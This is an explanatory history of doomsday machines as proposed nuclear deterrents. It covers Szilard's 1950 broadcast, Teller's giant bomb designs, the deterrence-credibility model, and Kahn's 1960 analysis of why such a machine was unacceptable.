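# Doomsday machines as deterrent threats: why world-destroying weapons were proposed and why they were judged not credible

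## What is a doomsday machine, and what must a deterrent threat do?

A doomsday machine is a device that would destroy all or nearly all human life, including its owner's, if an enemy committed a specified act. In the best-known version, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a computer would automatically set off the device if nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

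Kahn worked at RAND, a research corporation under contract to the US Air Force, and he offered the machine as something close to a caricature. The passage, which Air Force Magazine reprinted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, ends with Kahn rejecting the idea. The machine makes sense only in the context of nuclear deterrence, which American strategists worked out during the 1950s and 1960s as nuclear weapons changed.

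In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other country had such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953, and a 1954 American test released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. In a passage quoted in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings (Wohlstetter 2010), Kahn wrote that the largest hydrogen bombs changed the question from how much of a country an attack would destroy to whether the country would continue at all. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a type of missile that can travel between the two countries in about half an hour.

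### Gain, cost and belief

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a cost greater than what the act would gain. Suppose a government is weighing an attack. Call *G* what it expects to gain, *C* the loss it would suffer if the victim carried out the threatened retaliation, and *p* the probability, in the attacker's own estimate, that the victim would do so. In the simplest model the attacker holds back when

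*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the gain is worth 10 units and retaliation would do 1,000 units of harm, an attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at just over 1 in 100 should be deterred. The inequality depends on the attacker's belief about the victim's intentions, which strategists call the credibility of the threat, and not on the intentions themselves. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "Deterrence is about intentions", and he thought the hardest part was communicating one's own.

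The gain *G* must include any losses the attacker expects to avoid by attacking. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made this point in a draft memorandum to President Johnson on nuclear forces for the 1968 budget. He wrote that deterrence had to hold in a crisis, when the alternatives might look bad enough for a government to start a nuclear war.

The threatened side must also believe that restraint will spare it. Schelling's example is a man who calls out "One more step and I shoot". The words deter only if the listener takes them to mean that he will not shoot when the listener stops. Let *q* be the probability, again in the attacker's estimate, of suffering the same blow without having attacked. The condition then becomes

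(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*.

With the numbers above and a *q* of 5 in 100, *p* must exceed 6 in 100. If *q* is as large as *p*, even the most terrible harm won't deter an attack, because the attacker is just as likely to suffer it without attacking. Any chance of the weapon going off by accident adds to *q*.

A doomsday machine pushes *C* to its limit. This is attractive because *p* and *C* multiply, so a very large cost can make up for a very small probability. Kahn wrote that nations "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" than by the certainty of lesser damage. But *p* may fall as *C* rises, because destruction on that scale reaches the country that made the threat, and an attacker who knows this will doubt that anyone would carry it out. If *C* grows tenfold while *p* falls a hundredfold, the threat is a tenth as strong as before.

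A threat can still work even if carrying it out would harm whoever makes it. Schelling gave the example of pedestrians who step into a busy street against the lights. A truck would kill them if it hit them, but the drivers stop because they believe the pedestrians will keep walking.

### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation that the victim can still deliver afterward. During the 1950s many commentators assumed that deterrence would be automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. Kahn's RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter (1959) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends much less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many would survive an attack and reach their targets.

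Wohlstetter illustrated this with a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a power with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. He calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate places in very strong shelters, any one of them would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale. Few American bombers were safely in the air either. Public testimony from 1956 put their average flying time at 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the force was flying and ready for combat at all times.

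Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get through the air defences;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters or evacuation.

Of the steps a deterrent depends on, the decision to retaliate matters most for doomsday machines. An enemy might attempt decapitation, a strike that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation, and the surviving weapons would then go unused. A device that fires automatically avoids this problem because it doesn't need an order.

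### Massive retaliation and assured destruction

Two American policies applied these ideas, one before Kahn's book and one after. Under the first, massive retaliation, the United States reserved the right to answer aggression with a large-scale nuclear attack. In his speech *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles (1954), presented the policy largely as a way to save money. Security was costing the country more than $50 billion a year, and being ready to meet every attack on the spot meant preparing to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air. Dulles compared the alternative to a town where households lock their doors and rely on the police to punish burglars instead of keeping an armed guard in every home. The United States would rely on being able to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

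Dulles's example was Korea. He said the fighting there had stopped because the communist side faced the possibility that it would spread beyond the limits and methods they had selected. He never named nuclear weapons in the speech, but listeners understood that he meant them, and he soon had to explain how much he had promised. TIME's *STRATEGY*, a 1954 report on a press conference, quotes him as saying, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly." He had promised the capacity to retaliate, but the president would decide whether to use it, and an enemy would have to guess the decision.

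The guess became harder as Soviet forces grew and any American attack risked a devastating reply. By the mid-1960s McNamara was planning around what he called assured destruction. His "Mutual Deterrence" speech of 18 September 1967 defined it as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor at any time, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The ability had to be real, and the enemy had to believe in it. It meant "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor". McNamara said that the alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

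Mutual assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. It does not require equal forces. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara put the number of intercontinental missiles in 1966 at 934 for the United States and between 310 and 364 for the Soviet Union. Yet he estimated that by the mid-1970s, without the planned American defences, a Soviet attack on both military targets and cities could kill more than 100 million Americans. He considered a programme to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible attack, but rejected it as very expensive and probably infeasible. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded, coined the acronym MAD as an insult.

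This logic has the odd consequence that defending against missiles can be destabilising, as McNamara argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A photo caption in a National Security Archive collection (2021) describes Kosygin at the lunch as "bemused". McNamara's reasoning was that a working system to protect cities would reduce the damage its owner expected from retaliation, and so weaken what deterred it from attacking. The other side would then have reason to build more missiles to restore the threat.

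Under both policies, the president would have had to order the retaliation, and planners measured the damage to the enemy's society, not to humanity as a whole. Some scientists have since argued that the effects could not be confined to the enemy, because soot from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter, a global cooling with widespread crop failure.

### Three kinds of act to deter

A threat that works against one act may fail against another. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, therefore divided deterrence by the act it is meant to prevent. Type I deters a direct attack on one's own country, such as a surprise missile strike on American bomber bases. Type II uses strategic threats to deter a severe provocation short of a direct attack, such as a Soviet move against Western Europe. Type III deters lesser provocations through limited responses, military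 or otherwise, that deny the aggressor any gain.

For Type II, Kahn asked his readers to imagine a new crisis over West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. The United States has an excellent Type I deterrent but has done nothing about Type II. If the Russians gradually increase pressure on the city, American negotiators will hint at something very violent but avoid saying what, Kahn wrote, because nothing they could spell out would be credible. Both sides know that an American nuclear attack over Berlin would bring a nuclear attack on American cities.

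Kahn did think that the United States had a strong deterrent over Berlin, and it fits his description of Type III deterrence. A humiliating loss there would drive Washington to about double its defence budget, to perhaps $100 billion a year, and would push the NATO allies into a closer union. The Russians would gain a city but face a far stronger West. The Americans could be expected to respond this way. Kahn concluded that threats of mutual homicide or world annihilation were ill-advised for deterring anything except an attack on one's own country, since even a government that meant them seriously would not be believed.

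### Two properties under one name

The phrase "doomsday machine" combines two properties, and a weapon can have one without the other. "Doomsday" refers to how much the weapon destroys, and "machine", in Kahn's version, means that no person decides whether it goes off.

A weapon can be automatic or world-destroying without being both. Schelling's minefield is automatic but kills only whoever walks into it. Kahn also considered a world-destroying device that the leaders themselves would control, without a computer. In his "No Cities" speech of June 1962, McNamara proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should strike back at Soviet military forces and spare the civilian population. That response had neither property, since people would give the order and the damage, though enormous, would have a limit.

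| | People still decide | The response is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited destruction** | McNamara's 1962 plan to strike military forces and spare cities | Schelling's minefield, which goes off when an intruder crosses it |
| **Destruction of all or nearly all human life** | A world-destroying device under the leaders' control, as Kahn considered it | Kahn's Doomsday Machine |

Real arrangements often fall between retaliation ordered by leaders and automatic retaliation. Under predelegation, commanders are authorized in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their leaders. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. People still decide, but they have only minutes. A fail-deadly system, the opposite of a fail-safe one, retaliates when control is lost. The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s went some way toward this.

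A leader's claim that retaliation will be automatic does not make it so. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. On 22 October 1962, in his address on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy said that any nuclear missile launched from the island would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling discusses both threats and notes that Kennedy's clashed with Kennedy's own policy of matching the response to the provocation. He still found it not entirely incredible, and thought that announcing it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. But both leaders could have changed their minds, so both threats belong in the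 left-hand column.

The usual objection to such a threat is that nobody would carry it out. Kahn wrote that once a president's anger had cooled, he would see that no retaliation could undo the damage, and revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. Schelling expected the Soviets to assume that the Americans would think again and find a way to give them "one more chance". A threatener therefore needs commitment, a step taken in advance that removes or penalises the option of backing down. An automatic device is the most complete form of commitment, because nobody has to be willing to destroy the world when the time comes. The objection then loses its force, provided that the enemy believes the device exists and works.

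The objection to the automatic device is that nobody could stop it. A false alarm or a programming error would set it off as surely as a real attack, and so would a small attack that both governments wanted to settle by negotiation. People accept automatic triggering in minefields because a mistake there kills only a few people. Kahn objected to his own machine because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

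Giving leaders back control of the machine would let them stop it, but would also give an enemy fresh reason to doubt that they would ever use it. Kahn also thought that neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions of dollars on a version that gave a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

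## Who first described a world-destroying weapon, and did anyone ask for one?

Ten years before Kahn's book, the physicist Leo Szilard warned American radio listeners that hydrogen bombs could be used to kill everyone on earth, and explained what a government might gain by threatening it. In 1954 another physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to build bombs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons, and proposed them to a committee that advised the US government. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.) Only a request for support shows that somebody wanted such a weapon, since people also describe terrible weapons to warn or to speculate.

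The idea is older than either episode. *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), retells a story from Robert Serber, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Serber recalled that during the war Teller kept a list of imaginary nuclear weapons on a blackboard in his office. The delivery method for the last and largest was "Backyard", because the bomb would probably kill everyone on Earth and so "there was no use carting it anywhere".

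This is Serber's recollection alone, published in 1992, and the entry reads as a joke. Teller was speculating, and nothing in the story suggests that he asked for the bomb. But the idea is strategically serious because such a bomb would not have to reach enemy territory or get through air defences, two of the six hurdles that Wohlstetter later listed for a retaliatory force.

### The broadcast of February 1950

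President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Government scientists had argued about it in secret since the first Soviet atomic test. In October 1949 most of the scientists on the government's advisory committee had written that there was "no inherent limit" to the bomb's destructive power and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". In a minority opinion, two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called it "an evil thing considered in any light". On 12 February 1950 Albert Einstein warned that, if the work succeeded, the annihilation of all life on earth would become technically possible.

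Two weeks later, on Sunday 26 February, four scientists discussed the bomb on the University of Chicago Round Table, an unscripted programme broadcast on NBC. Hans Bethe had directed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, the physicist Frederick Seitz and the chemist Harrison Brown had worked on the wartime plutonium project, and Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939. In the pamphlet of the broadcast, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), by Bethe, Brown and colleagues, Szilard says he wanted the discussion because the president had announced that the country would make hydrogen bombs but had not explained what they were, and because many of the newspaper stories were false.

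The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the discussion in its April issue. When Brown raised radioactivity, Bethe said that enough hydrogen bombs might poison the air and make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs. He was thinking of bombs deliberately built to spread dangerous radioactivity, which he believed could kill everybody.

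Szilard then asked who would want to kill everybody, and answered that a government could gain from being able to do it without ever wanting to. He imagined the United States on the point of winning a war against the Soviet Union after perhaps ten years of fighting. The Russians could tell the Americans to come no farther and to drop no atomic bombs on them, "or else we will detonate our H-bombs and kill everybody". Szilard did not think the Americans could go forward after that. Because either country could make the same threat, he said that both could be "invincible".

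Brown asked whether any nation would really kill everyone on earth rather than accept defeat, and whether the Americans would. Szilard said he did not know about either country, but he thought that both might threaten it. He asked, "And who will take the risk then not to take that threat seriously?"

Brown wanted to know what a desperate government would do, but Szilard thought the winning side would not need to know, because a small chance of killing everyone would be enough to stop it. The demand in his example was also fairly modest, since the Americans would give up complete victory but keep their country and whatever they had already won. He did not discuss whether the threat would work as well for a government that demanded more or was not facing defeat.

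Szilard also imagined a losing government using his weapon to stop a war on bad terms, while Kahn's machine was meant to prevent the first attack. In Szilard's example, people rather than a machine would have to carry out the threat. Brown had therefore found the weak point of the left-hand column in the table above more than two years before either country tested a hydrogen bomb.

Brown then asked whether a country could spread radioactivity that would kill everyone in the United States, for example, without killing its own people. Szilard said that the attacker would have to rely on the winds, and that nobody yet knew enough about the weather to say whether this would work. Brown drew what he called the ironical conclusion that it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than only some people, and Szilard agreed.

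That exchange gives one reason a government might end up with a world-destroying threat without seeking the most terrible one available. Szilard expected the temptation to be greatest for a country that could not get its large bombs to their targets. In 1950 this was a reasonable worry about both sides. By the end of the decade both were building intercontinental missiles, which greatly weakened that reason for wanting such a weapon.

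The speakers also disagreed about how far to trust governments to act sensibly. Bethe and eleven other scientists had just urged the United States to pledge not to use the hydrogen bomb first. Bethe thought the main reason to build it, and perhaps the only valid one, was to avoid facing a Russian ultimatum without one. Szilard said the sentiment of the scientists' statement had impressed him more than its logic, and he attributed that sentiment to a general uneasiness among scientists. In 1939 Americans had agreed that bombing cities was wrong. By 1945 they had burned Japanese cities with jellied gasoline and then used the atomic bomb. Scientists readily agreed that the country could not trust Russia, he said, but they also wondered, "To what extent can we trust ourselves?"

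Nobody on the programme suggested that the United States should build the weapon Szilard had described. His remark that "we may threaten to do it" could be read as a proposal, but he said it straight after admitting that he did not know what either government would do, and it makes more sense as a prediction than as advice. The speakers recommended defence instead. Szilard thought it would be lunacy to enter a hydrogen bomb race without dispersing the population of the coastal cities, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion a year. He added that dispersal would not help at all against bombs built for radioactivity.

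### "Oracles of annihilation"

The broadcast made news, and three days later David Lilienthal attacked it. Lilienthal had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. According to the New York Herald Tribune's account of his speech, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted, he deplored the panic that "oracles of annihilation" were spreading and singled out the four speakers as part of a "new cult of doom". He said their talk would not intimidate Russia, build trust between nations, or help anyone judge calmly what the country's security required. It only made people feel hopeless and helpless, he said, and those feelings helped the communists. He called the idea of moving some 30 million people out of the big eastern cities "highly intellectual nonsense".

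Lilienthal also charged that the speakers' concrete suggestions "contained ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of". Bethe had shared some of this worry. He said on the programme that he had opposed public talk about the bomb before Truman's decision, because it told the Russians that the Americans thought the weapon feasible. After Truman announced the decision, Bethe thought informing the public was more important. Lilienthal's complaint was narrower and concerned a particular way of using the bomb that Truman's announcement had not mentioned.

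Szilard replied in a letter that the Herald Tribune published on 4 March. He pointed out that Lilienthal had objected that the statements were frightening, not that they were untrue. Szilard agreed that it does no good to shout "fire" at people who are looking for a hidden exit in a theatre, but "if the house is actually on fire" he was against keeping it secret to spare the occupants a scare. He also rejected any suggestion that the scientists lacked restraint, because they had been discussing the bomb behind closed doors since October and, with a single exception, had made no public comment until the president had spoken. Neither Truman nor the AEC had since explained what the decision involved, so the scientists would have to say whatever they could from published information.

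Lilienthal's charge about the Russians is hard to test. Some later evidence partly supports it, although it concerns a different sort of weapon. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at 50 megatons. Wellerstein (2021) reports in *An unearthly spectacle* that several of the bomb's designers later wrote that they had been partly inspired by speculation in the foreign press in May 1960 about bombs of a thousand megatons or more. But Soviet officials were already interested in very large bombs, having started work on one of 20 to 30 megatons in 1956.

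Scientists who assessed the broadcast's claim in 1950 took the physics seriously but saw no urgent danger. The physicist Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, wrote that May in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some public statements about the bomb described real physical possibilities but concerned events too improbable "to warrant serious consideration at the moment". He was writing about frightening statements in general, but the description fits Szilard's well.

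James Arnold of the University of Chicago made a fuller check that autumn. He concluded that a bomb that killed nearly everyone might be possible, but that building it would take years and be such a burden that there was no "immediate danger". He doubted that it would kill everyone. The newspaper article on his findings, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, greatly overstated them in its headline. When the New York Times set Arnold's view against Szilard's in its Sunday science column, The Harvard Crimson (1950) summarized the result as leaving "some people relatively alive". Its writer was more horrified by how easily the Times had accepted the subject than by the scientists' shop talk.

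Arnold's correction matters more to physics than to strategy. A government about to win a war would hardly press on because a few people in lucky places might survive. Szilard's threat needed only a loss that no victory could be worth, and Arnold's correction did not rule that out. His estimate of the burden weakens the threat more, since a government would have to spend heavily for years on a weapon that it hopes never to use.

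### Teller's "bigger bangs"

In the spring of 1954, a few months before Teller made his proposal in July, the United States tested several hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in a series called Operation Castle. The largest released 15 megatons. Teller was the leading figure at the newer of the country's two weapons laboratories, at Livermore in California. The one hydrogen bomb Livermore tested in the series was a dud, and the AEC cancelled the test of another that used the same principle.

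Teller was speaking to the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the AEC. Its chairman was now Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb an evil thing in 1949. The committee met from 12 to 15 July at Albuquerque and Los Alamos to hear each laboratory's plans. Several groups that advised on or represented military needs sat in.

According to the minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954), Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained on 14 July that the country had been designing bombs in the spirit of people who "want to be able to do anything". He wanted designers to settle on a few types that the armed forces needed and to make each as good as possible. He thought the existing classes of hydrogen bomb already covered strategic attack and that the gaps were in smaller, tactical weapons.

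Teller spoke that afternoon of "the possibility of much bigger bangs", according to Wellerstein. Livermore was working on two designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000. Sundial would have been roughly 670 times as powerful as the largest Castle test.

The members discussed it the next day, after Teller had left. James Fisk was willing to endorse Livermore's work on small weapons, but the "10,000 MT gadget" concerned him, and he wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into such things. The thought of the bomb had shocked Walter Whitman, who said it would contaminate the earth. Rabi thought the talk about it was "an advertising stunt" that nobody should take too seriously.

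Whitman objected to the weapon itself, while Fisk worried about the laboratory's priorities and Rabi doubted that there was a real proposal to object to. The committee then spent longer on what was wrong with Livermore than on the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann said that the laboratory was in effect defining its job as doing something riskier than Los Alamos, which left it without a real programme of its own. Rabi complained that it had no responsibility for any necessary part of the weapons programme, and wanted the AEC to insist on a full-time director. These criticisms suggest that Livermore may have proposed Sundial because nobody had told it what was needed.

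Rabi reported to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, in a letter of 16 July. Its released text does not mention the giant bombs (General Advisory Committee, 1954). The committee praised Livermore's diagnosis of its failed test, expressed "a certain concern" about the programme as a whole and suggested giving firm authority to a full-time director. It also urged the AEC to match each class of weapon to a military mission, much as Bradbury had proposed.

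Government censors removed almost all of Teller's presentation from the released minutes, and what is left gives no military use for a 10,000-megaton bomb. It does not describe the bomb as a deterrent or connect it with the kind of threat Szilard had imagined. The members' remarks do not mention a military purpose either. That would be a strange omission if Teller had made a strong case for one, but it is weak evidence about a talk whose text is missing.

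The minutes contain one account of what the Air Force wanted. On the evening of Teller's talk, von Neumann reported a recent conversation with the head of operations research at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. He said SAC was greatly interested in large weapons but now saw its main task as destroying enemy aircraft on the ground, which its existing bombs could essentially do. Its complaint was about the aircraft that had to carry them, so a bomb far too large for any aircraft would not have helped.

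It is also uncertain whether Sundial would have been a doomsday machine, though it was certainly proposed, unlike Szilard's weapon. A 1963 study estimated that a bomb of its size, exploded high above the ground, could start fires across an area about the size of France. Whitman feared that it would contaminate the whole earth, but he offered no calculation, and nobody in the released record claims that a single Sundial would kill everyone.

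Rabi was wrong to think it was only talk. Wellerstein found that Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years and produced at least 40 reports on it by March 1955. The laboratory planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956. A scientist who had known Teller well told Wellerstein he did not doubt Teller was serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb, "until the next enthusiasm took over."

The test never took place, and no public document fully explains why. Wellerstein's main source on the cancellation is a December 1955 memorandum called "Tsunami Problem", so the danger of the test was probably a factor. Lack of demand may have mattered as much. The advisers had not asked for the bomb, SAC had no aircraft that could deliver it, and Livermore soon had more useful work, including on hydrogen bombs small enough for submarine missiles.

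### What the armed forces asked for

The armed forces did ask for very large bombs. In 1957 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, made a 60-megaton bomb the command's top priority, to destroy cities and break open bunkers deep inside mountains. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, asked President Eisenhower whether a weapon on that scale was consistent with moral law. The study Eisenhower then ordered found the bomb probably "not appropriate", mainly because of the bad publicity it would bring. It also concluded that large bombs raised no moral issues beyond those raised by other weapons of mass destruction. SAC kept pressing for the bomb, but Eisenhower limited the total size of the 1958 tests, which left no room for it.

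The nearest thing to an official request for a weapon in Gnomon's class came that same year, a few months after Sputnik, when the Air Force chief of staff asked the AEC to study whether bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons were feasible. According to an internal Air Force history, the staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon "might be feasible but not desirable". Deadly radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders, and the bomb might be impractical even to test. In April 1959 the Air Force Council put off taking a position.

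The first of those reasons, that the radioactivity could not be confined to the enemy, had also led Szilard to think that a country might threaten the whole world with it. The Air Force saw the spread as a defect because it wanted a weapon to use against one country in a war.

On the Soviet side, Khrushchev did want a giant bomb to frighten people. In July 1961 his scientists suggested a 100-megaton bomb, and he reportedly said that it should hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles". The version tested that October was cut to half power. Two weeks before the test, Khrushchev had told a Communist Party congress that the full bomb existed, but that exploding it even in the remotest place would probably "break our own windows". He was threatening an enemy's cities, and he never claimed that the bomb would destroy the world.

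His test revived American interest. Scientists at Livermore wrote that the government should reconsider weapons of up to 1,000 megatons for possible military use. A scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, observed in early 1962 that the military would like a few very large bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons". In March 1963 McNamara issued a formal requirement for a very large bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. His deputy specified that it should have the largest yield possible in a bomb that a B-52 could carry, without further nuclear tests. The laboratories estimated that yield at 50 to 65 megatons.

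No published American requirement went further than that. It called for a bomb that an aircraft would carry to a target, not one that could be left in the backyard. A few months later, McNamara defended the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere. He told Congress that the country had "no great interest" in very high yields, and the United States never built the bomb.

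There is no public evidence that either government set a requirement for a world-destroying weapon in these years. The evidence is incomplete, because the censors who released some of the Gnomon reports to Wellerstein blacked out nearly everything except their dates and numbers. The full reports might show what Livermore thought the bomb was for. But a military requirement would probably have left traces elsewhere, as the requests for 60 megatons and for the B-52 bomb did.

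## What did Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine do, and why did he reject it?

Kahn described a world-destroying weapon in 1960 to argue against it, and against a way of thinking about deterrence that seemed to lead to it. His book *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of 12 hours of lectures at Princeton in 1959. It has more than 650 pages and, according to the compendium by John Wohlstetter, sold 30,000 copies. About ten of its pages deal with three imaginary devices: the Doomsday Machine, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine and the Homicide Pact Machine. Kahn covered the same ground, often in the same words, in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), an article in the journal Daedalus that explains some of his reasons more fully.

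### Five good marks and one failure

Kahn asked his readers to assume that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would protect it from attack, perhaps by burying it deep underground, and link it to a computer connected to sensors all over the country. The computer would set off the device if, "say, five nuclear bombs" exploded over the United States.

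Both numbers were placeholders. Ten billion dollars was roughly a fifth of the country's annual defence spending. With a threshold of five explosions, a single American bomb going off by accident would not trigger the machine, but an enemy who knew the threshold could explode four bombs without triggering it.

Kahn thought the Doomsday Machine would seem to be the "ideal" Type I deterrent, the kind that prevents a direct attack, if one set aside programming errors, which he called an important technical consideration. If Khrushchev ordered an attack, he would die along with the Soviet population. Kahn stressed Khrushchev's own death because most deterrents kill populations and leave the decision makers alive. In the simple model of deterrence, the cost *C* is the loss that the decision maker would feel, and a leader with a good shelter may feel the loss of a city less than the loss of his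 own life.

Kahn then named six qualities that a deterrent should have and judged the machine on each.

| A deterrent should be | Kahn's verdict on the machine | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Better than any rival | Nobody could devise anything more frightening |
| Inexorable | Better than any rival | It is almost invulnerable and simple, and nobody can lose the will to use it |
| Persuasive | Better than any rival | Even the most simple-minded could understand what it would do |
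| Cheap | Probably better than any rival | It would cost little beside existing spending on weapons |
| Not accident-prone | Better than its rivals, though still not safe enough | It has few buttons and few places where trouble could start |
| Controllable | Fails | Nobody could intervene, and a failure would kill everyone |

Kahn used "inexorable" to mean that the enemy could not escape the punishment. Ordinary retaliation required many complex parts to work together almost perfectly, within seconds, amid the confusion after an attack. It also required people who would not waver out of humanity or in response to new enemy threats. The machine would avoid most of the hurdles that Albert Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force had to clear, because nobody would have to decide to retaliate and no weapon would have to reach the Soviet Union.

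Most surprisingly, Kahn rated the machine well on accidents. He compared it with missiles on submarines, missiles in silos and bombers kept in the air, all of which put many weapons in many hands. He thought an accidental or unauthorized firing was less likely with one simple device, whose designers could see where trouble might occur and take precautions. He added that the probability would still be too high to accept. Unlike an accident with one of the other weapons, an accident with the machine would kill everyone.

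Kahn rated the machine as cheap compared with the weapons it might replace, but he expected it to cost enough to prompt a thorough review of its budget and operation. He thought the project could never survive the reviewers' questions.

The machine fails on control for two reasons. No person could stop it, and the disaster would be too great if deterrence failed. A human operator would not solve the second problem. Kahn said that even a version under the leaders' reliable control was "still not controllable enough".

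An officer briefing his superiors on a new deterrent might cover only the first five qualities, and the Doomsday Machine might look better on those than any alternative. Since the machine was still unacceptable, Kahn's main conclusion was that some of the weapons people were proposing were also unacceptable, or that people were talking about weapons in the wrong way. He thought that very likely both were true.

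### Two criminal codes

The basic machine would respond only to a nuclear attack. Kahn then considered adapting it to lesser provocations, such as a Soviet move against West Berlin. The computer of this Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would be given everything it needed to be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would write a Soviet Criminal Code, listing in great detail the acts forbidden to the Soviets, and would announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn imagined that logicians, and "some so-called practical men", might believe that this solved every problem of deterrence, because the Soviets would not dare to violate the code and the Americans could forget about defence.

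Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build a machine of their own. Each government would then race to publish its code first, both for prestige and because the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. Once both codes were published, each machine would violate the other side's code simply by existing. If both computers worked as promised, the world would end as soon as either one detected the other side's machine.

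Even if the United States published first and the Soviets believed in its machine and gave up the race, Kahn thought it would be impossible to draw a useful and unambiguous line for most minor provocations, and perhaps difficult even for major ones. A code might forbid a blockade of West Berlin, for example, and the computer would have to decide whether a week of slow document checks on the roads into the city counted as one. Kahn expected the first difference in interpretation to destroy the world.

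A vague code is also a poor deterrent, because the Soviets have less reason to hold back if the machine may punish them for something they thought the code allowed. In the simple model, *q* could come close to *p* for a government that cannot tell whether it is obeying.

### The Homicide Pact

Kahn's third device, which required no new invention, was called the Homicide Pact Machine in the book and the Suicide Pact Machine in the Daedalus article. He described it as an attempt to make any failure of Type I deterrence lead automatically to mutual homicide. Its supporters wanted the two sides to share the work of deterrence, with each ready to destroy the other and neither cheating by buying effective protection for its own society. This description closely fits what was later called mutual assured destruction, including McNamara's argument against defending cities.

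Kahn thought that humanitarians and neutral countries should clearly prefer the Homicide Pact to the Doomsday Machine because it threatened two societies rather than the whole world. For American patriots, it had many of the same drawbacks, though less extreme. Its major advantage was that nobody would be "in the bizarre situation of being killed with his own equipment". Intellectuals might not see the difference, he wrote, but policy makers and practical men preferred to be killed by the other side. He thought the pact was so dangerous because some people no longer found that preference strange.

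The pact was dangerous because governments were close to adopting it. Almost nobody wanted a Doomsday Machine, but Kahn said that the pact had already been NATO's policy, only half intentionally, and that the United States had recently come extremely close to adopting it on purpose. He also saw no sign that the Soviets meant to keep their side of the bargain by no longer trying to survive a nuclear war. He read a January 1960 speech by Khrushchev as evidence that they were cutting conventional forces partly to become better at fighting one.

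If the Americans alone left their people undefended, they could no longer make any threat over a provocation such as Berlin. Kahn elsewhere compared this policy to signing a nonaggression treaty with the Soviets and handing over almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it.

### Why nobody should build one

Kahn's objections to the Doomsday Machine are independent of one another, and some would survive changes to the design that removed others.

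Kahn objected that a failure would kill too many people. He asked how many people it would be acceptable to risk to protect the country from surprise attack, if it was unacceptable to risk all three billion then alive. He believed that the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate 100 or 200 million deaths from the immediate effects of an all-out war, partly because they thought the war a remote possibility and did not really expect the result to be so bad. But they would not buy a system that put one or two billion people at risk, even if it made deterrence more reliable. He thought they would look first at weaker deterrents that would do less harm if they failed, and might even consider a dangerous degree of unilateral disarmament.

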